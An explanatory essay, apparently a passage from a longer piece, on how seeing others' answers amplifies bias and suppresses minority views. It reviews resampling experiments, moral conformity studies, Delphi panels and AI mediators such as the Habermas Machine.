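Participants who worked alone chose the colour that earned them a bonus 56.2 per cent of the time, and those who saw the previous wave's answers chose it 61.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy also rose, from 60.8 to 64.6 per cent. In a comparison group that received no bonus for either colour, seeing others' answers raised accuracy from 60.4 to 65.4 per cent without increasing the preference for an arbitrarily assigned colour.

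The groups in this experiment included both people paid for blue and people paid for green, but the researchers translated earlier answers into each reader's own colour. If six of the eight earlier participants had chosen the colour they were paid for, someone paid for blue read that six had chosen blue. Everyone therefore saw answers that appeared to come from people who shared their bias.

### Resampling the answers people see

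Hardy and colleagues reduced this amplification by changing which answers people saw. They gave each answer x from person j a weight:

w = p(x) / qⱼ(x)

In this formula, qⱼ(x) is the probability that person j, with their particular bias, would give this answer to this picture, and p(x) is the probability that a typical member of the target population would. The researchers divided each weight by the total, then drew the answers to display using the results as probabilities. They could draw the same answer more than once.

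For example, suppose a picture is evenly balanced and four people are each biased enough to answer "green" 75 per cent of the time. Three of them answer "green" and one answers "blue". If the target population is unbiased, p(x) is 0.5 for either answer. Each "green" gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 0.67, and the "blue" gets 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. The weights add up to 4, so each "green" has a one in six chance of selection on each draw and the "blue" has a one in two chance. The next participants will see an even split on average instead of three to one. If all four people had answered "green", which would happen 32 per cent of the time, the next participants would have seen no "blue", because resampling can only select from answers that someone in the group gave.

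The second experiment tested the method on 2,464 people. This time, everyone in a group was paid for the same colour. People chose that colour 54.0 per cent of the time alone, 56.7 per cent after seeing others' answers and 54.5 per cent after seeing resampled answers. Their accuracy was 57.4, 63.0 and 62.1 per cent respectively, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Resampling therefore removed about four fifths of the added bias and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

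In the third experiment, with 960 people, the researchers passed on each person's answer with a probability proportional to the estimated size of that person's bias, much as people with strong views may post more on social media. People chose the paid colour 52.7 per cent of the time when answering alone, 57.6 per cent after seeing this skewed selection and 54.0 per cent after seeing a resampled version of it.

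Exactly half the pictures had more dots of the paid colour, so the published averages also show how often people were right when that colour was the correct answer and when it was not.

| Experiment and condition | Chose paid colour | Correct overall | Correct when paid colour was more common | Correct when it was less common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, alone | 56.2% | 60.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% |
| 1, saw others' answers | 61.8% | 64.6% | 76.4% | 52.8% |
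| 2, alone | 54.0% | 57.4% | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| 2, saw others' answers | 56.7% | 63.0% | 69.7% | 56.3% |
| 2, saw resampled answers | 54.5% | 62.1% | 66.6% | 57.6% |
| 3, saw skewed answers | 57.6% | 59.4% | 67.0% | 51.8% |
| 3, saw resampled answers | 54.0% | 59.9% | 63.9% | 55.9% |

In the first experiment, all of the gain in accuracy came from pictures where the right answer was also the welcome one. When the right answer was unwelcome, people did slightly worse than if they had worked alone. Overall accuracy can therefore rise even if people get no better, or get worse, at recognising an unwelcome truth. With the skewed selection in the third experiment, people did barely better than chance on pictures where the right answer was unwelcome.

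### Who chooses the target

In all three experiments, the participants, all in the United States, judged coloured dots, and the researchers created the bias with money, so the results are not evidence about cultural values. Hardy and colleagues warn that adjusting what people see may have less effect on complex topics that involve their identities and experiences. People may also discount the answers of a group whose bias they know about.

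Resampling also requires someone to choose a target population. For the dots, an unbiased target was easy to justify because half the participants were paid for each colour. If everyone had been paid for green, the method could not have distinguished their shared bias from the evidence in the pictures. The researchers suggest that in other settings the target could be the population's average bias, but a view shared by the whole population would then not count as bias.

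On moral questions, the choice of target population determines whose view is treated as the distortion. Suppose the 20 judges from culture B see only one another's answers, of which 18 are "wrong" and two are "acceptable". The organisers resample these answers to match a population that is half A and half B, in which 57.5 per cent would say "wrong". Each "wrong" gets a weight of 0.575 ÷ 0.90 = 0.64, and each "acceptable" gets 0.425 ÷ 0.10 = 4.25. The two dissenters, a tenth of the group, would then supply 42.5 per cent of the answers that B's judges see. If the organisers matched the whole panel instead, the dissenters would supply 62 per cent, and B's judges would think that most of their own group finds the act acceptable.

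Organisers could avoid this by telling B's judges what people in each culture answered. That would also give the judges more information than a resampled set of votes would.

### Persuasion, conformity and silence

Suppose the organisers tell the whole panel that 62 judges called the act acceptable and 38 called it wrong, then ask everyone again. This time, only six of the judges from B answer "wrong". The other 12 dissenters may have been persuaded that the act is acceptable, or they may have conformed, giving the majority's answer while still believing the act is wrong. They may also have skipped the question or left the panel.

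Persuasion, conformity and silence all produce the same count of "wrong" answers from B, but only persuasion reduces disagreement. Conformity and silence hide it, so a correction that works through them fails the test of minority retention. To tell the three apart, organisers can count how many people stopped answering, ask people again later in private, and ask about similar acts that the group never discussed. A persuaded judge should answer these new questions differently than they would have before.

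Persuasion and conformity overlap, because a person can sincerely change her mind just because many others disagree with her. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured how much people's answers change when they see numbers but no arguments. They took 135 dilemmas about subjects such as money, family and work from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas, saw information about the forum's verdicts, then judged them again. The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident.

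In a control group that saw nothing about other people's views, 5.3 per cent of judgements weakened, compared with 15.9 per cent among people who saw how the forum's users had split. Among those who saw the split, the rate was 27.3 per cent for people who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9 per cent for those in the majority. These rates imply that minority judgements made up about 41 per cent of this group's judgements but about 71 per cent of those that weakened. Publishing a tally can therefore shift a crowd towards its existing majority.

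Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Among those who were not already at the top of the confidence scale, 25.9 per cent of judgements strengthened, compared with 8.6 per cent in the control group. This happened more often among people in the majority.

Other participants saw how certain each side was, either alone or together with the split. Among those who saw both, majority members weakened 4.0 per cent of the time when their own side was at least as certain as the other, and 11.7 per cent when it was less certain. Minority members weakened 18.1 and 20.3 per cent of the time in the same two cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing minority members that their side is certain may therefore do little to keep them from weakening.

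Chen and colleagues could not tell whether participants conformed, reconsidered or did something else. Written explanations did not settle this, partly because they were optional. The participants mostly spoke English, and "minority" here means the people who gave the less common verdict, not a cultural group.

People may also give agreement among others more weight than it deserves. Lim and Lee (2020), in *Utility and use of accuracy cues in social learning of crowd preferences*, asked participants to guess how popular artworks were with a large crowd, then showed them the guesses of one to three others. Because the artworks' popularity could be measured, the researchers could calculate the best way to revise a guess. The number of other guesses was much more useful than the agreement between them for deciding how much to revise a guess, but participants relied on both to a similar extent.

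### Changed values or only changed choices

Seeing others' answers may affect a person's choice only while the answers are in view, or it may change what the person values, in which case the effect should last. *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection* (Calcott and Cushman, 2025) compared models of these two possibilities, using choices people made in moral dilemmas after learning how others had judged. The model in which social feedback updates a person's moral values explained the data better, because the change in people's choices lasted. The researchers conclude that norms may influence the strategies people use to make moral choices as well as the choices themselves. The study is a one-page conference abstract with no figures, so the size and duration of the effect are unclear.

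*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on fairness. Participants learned to predict which unequal divisions of money another person, the "teacher", would reject, and later made choices for themselves. Those who had adapted more closely to the teacher's preferences while learning were more likely to adopt them afterwards, especially the habit of rejecting divisions that were unfair in their own favour. The model that best explained the data assumes that people infer the teacher's underlying moral preference, which they could then apply to new cases.

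*The Effect of Social Information in the Dictator Game* (2019) found more evidence that people care about appearances. In this game, one person decides how to divide money with another. When participants learned how others had behaved, some moved towards that behaviour, others moved away from it and the rest ignored it. Both groups that moved cared about being seen as moral, and those who conformed were also sensitive to what others think. Anonymous answers should reduce this kind of influence, but organisers can't assume that everyone it affects will move towards the majority.

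Convergence among raters is therefore hard to interpret. If a minority's values really have changed, its members will sincerely report their new view, and comparing their answers with their current opinions will not show that the earlier view was lost. Organisers can detect the change only if they recorded everyone's answers before showing any feedback.

### Two minutes to agree

People in a discussion can give reasons as well as votes. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with the audiences of two conferences, using data from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. Participants first rated how acceptable controversial actions were, such as an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, from 0 to 10. They also rated their confidence. Then they formed groups of three and had two minutes to agree on a shared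 rating or report that they could not. In Buenos Aires, participants then gave new individual ratings.

The researchers tested two explanations of how groups reach agreement. If the majority wins, groups with two similar ratings and one very different rating should agree most easily. If someone in the middle mediates, agreement should be easiest when the ratings are evenly spaced, such as 1, 5 and 9. The results supported mediation, because among groups whose ratings spanned equally wide ranges, those with evenly spaced ratings were more likely to agree. Agreement was also more likely when the middle person was confident and the person who found the action least acceptable was not. The middle person's initial rating had the most influence on the group's rating.

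This is encouraging for groups that contain a real moderate, but less so for a lone dissenter. If a group's ratings are 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the middle person's rating is 9. If that person has the most influence, the group's answer will be closer to the two who already agreed. Navajas and colleagues found that lopsided groups like this one were less likely to become more moderate when they reached a consensus.

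The average opinion became more extreme in 41.1 per cent of all the Buenos Aires debates and more moderate in 42.5 per cent. Discussion therefore did not consistently move opinions in either direction, although the shifts towards moderation were larger on average (1.49 points, compared with 1.11).

At least some of the agreement reflected private changes of opinion as well as public politeness. In groups that reached a consensus, each extreme member's initial rating influenced the final individual rating of the member at the other extreme, with a coefficient of 0.33. The coefficient was close to zero in groups that did not agree and among 98 students who rated the actions twice without discussion. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* likewise found that members' private ratings of moral dilemmas varied less after a discussion than before it. Neither result shows that people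 were persuaded by reasons, since people can also privately adopt a view because others in their group hold it.

Private ratings also don't show whether a dissenter spoke during the discussion. *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* measured this by recording groups discussing trolley dilemmas. Two coders noted whether people in each recording had argued for both sides or only one, and they agreed on 89 per cent of the recordings. If organisers compared such codes with the ratings people gave beforehand, they could count the discussions in which somebody disagreed but nobody said so.

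### Dissenters on expert panels

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately and usually anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers, and then answer again. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, the summary may contain averages, a measure of spread and the panellists' comments. Some researchers pass on comments only from people whose ratings were unusually high or low, which gives dissenters a chance to persuade the others.

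Feedback doesn't always bring a panel closer to agreement. In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2021) studied experts who judged whether categories were relevant. Opinions moved further towards the group when the feedback showed that at least 75 per cent of the panel considered a category relevant, but tended to move against it when the figure was lower. Experts' sociodemographic and professional characteristics did not significantly explain these shifts.

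*Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* followed 55 people through two online panels that combined feedback with discussion. They changed 47 per cent of 1,846 answers, moving 28 per cent towards the panel's median and 19 per cent away from it. Both panels received feedback, so the figures do not show how many answers would have changed without it. Some of the movement towards the median may have occurred because unusually high or low answers tend to be less extreme the second time.

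A panel can also appear to agree because dissenters leave. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority views may be more likely to drop out, which would make the final consensus look stronger than it is. If the 18 judges from B who call the act wrong all left the imaginary panel, the share calling it acceptable would rise from 62 to 76 per cent without anyone changing their mind. If those who stayed then behaved like the experts in Barrios and colleagues' study, a result above 75 per cent would draw some of the remaining dissenters towards the majority in the next round, through either conformity or persuasion.

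Nobody seems to know how often this happens. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of published studies, found that researchers usually did not discuss why panellists had left. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* adds that researchers seldom openly report changes in who remains. It also notes that panellists may endorse whatever seems professionally or culturally acceptable, even if they disagree. On anonymous panels, it notes, they may still defer to authority if they can see one another's institutions. Organisers could at least publish the first-round answers of everyone who left, separately for each cultural group.

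### Statements written by an AI mediator

Organisers can ask people to approve a shared text instead of a shared rating. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator for this purpose, the Habermas Machine. It used Chinchilla, a language model much weaker than current ones. In the experiments, 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

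Each member wrote a short opinion in private. One model wrote many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predictions as in a ranked-choice election to select which statements to show. Members then ranked the selected statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce revised versions.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. Outside judges found no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

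To measure how dissent entered the statements, the researchers converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". With the majority's opinions at 0 and the minority's at 1, the first statements averaged 0.29, in proportion to the minority's average share of 29 per cent of members. After the criticisms, the average rose to 0.36. Objecting therefore gave the minority more than proportional influence, although the statements were still closer to the majority's opinions.

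This measure is rough because people's positions on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in their own ratings of the issue. A text could also have a position of 0.36 because it reports two opposing views, which would let readers see the minority's dissent, or because it is a vague compromise that mentions neither.

Members' own opinions moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions that began with some disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent, depending on the sample. In one sample, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. A minority can therefore gain influence over the text even as it loses members.

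In another sample, members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and the groups did not converge. Chen and colleagues did find that a bare tally changes people's judgements, but their tallies summarised about 400 verdicts per dilemma on average, while these participants read the opinions of only a few people. Chen and colleagues also counted people as weakened if they became less confident without changing sides, which may not affect group agreement, the measure used in the other study.

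Mediation itself may have brought people together. The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later views reflected the initial views of the rest of their group. In an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may not depend on AI. The researchers found no sign that people moved towards the majority simply because they had read more statements on its side. These results are more consistent with persuasion than with exposure to a majority. However, participants knew that their group would see a common statement, and the researchers did not ask them again weeks later.

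### Larger groups and later proposals

In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that organisers could change the voting rule inside such a system to give minorities more influence. Researchers had tried rules in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine ranging from weighing everyone's preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied participant. Because the rule is explicit, outsiders can inspect and dispute it. But the system applies the rule to predicted rankings, so a minority whose preferences the model predicts badly could lose influence under any rule.

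Summaries of much larger groups appear to represent minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives. Every model tested represented the opinions of participants who thought their view was a minority one less well than those of other participants. Length may be part of the problem, since a view held by 2 per cent of people would get six words in a 300-word summary that gave every opinion equal space.

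Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising statements for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim for consensus. Tessler and colleagues had replied to a similar worry in 2024, writing that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement without agreeing with all of it. Whether they do depends on what the organisers ask them to approve. "Does this describe our views fairly?" leaves more room for dissent than "Do you agree with this?", which is close to what Tessler and colleagues asked in their experiments.

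Another proposal is to have AI representatives deliberate in people's place. *Habermolt* (2026) suggests this because AI mediation still requires participants to read, write and return as the debate develops. Representatives might keep busy people from dropping out, but they would have to predict when their users would refuse to compromise, and language models have been poor at predicting which individuals dissent.

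AI could also help people who are reluctant to speak. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decision-making, describes a system in which a group member with a minority view tells it privately to a chatbot, which then presents the view to the group as its own. This protects the dissenter, but the others may not realise that one of them holds the view, and a published record would have to say that a member held it. The review also cites a study in which an AI devil's advocate that challenged the majority did little to improve how groups used AI advice.

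### Groups that mix cultures

None of these experiments mixed people from different cultures in the same groups to test what happens to the minority culture's views. Navajas and colleagues worked in two countries but recorded only people's age and gender, so they could not test whether culture affected who yielded to the others.

Small groups could be particularly hard on a minority culture, because many of its judges would have to defend their view alone. If organisers divided the imaginary panel into random groups of three, a judge from B would have a 65 per cent chance of being the only one from B in her group. In groups of five, the chance would be 42 per cent.

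An experiment could compare groups that contain one judge from B with groups that contain two or three. The researchers would record everyone's opinion beforehand, note who spoke and who left, and ask everyone again in private some weeks later, including about acts the groups had not discussed. If B's judges gave way only when they were the sole judge from B in their group, and later returned to their earlier view, they would have been conforming. If they kept the new view and applied it to new cases, their values would have changed. The same test could show whether A's judges had learned anything from B's.
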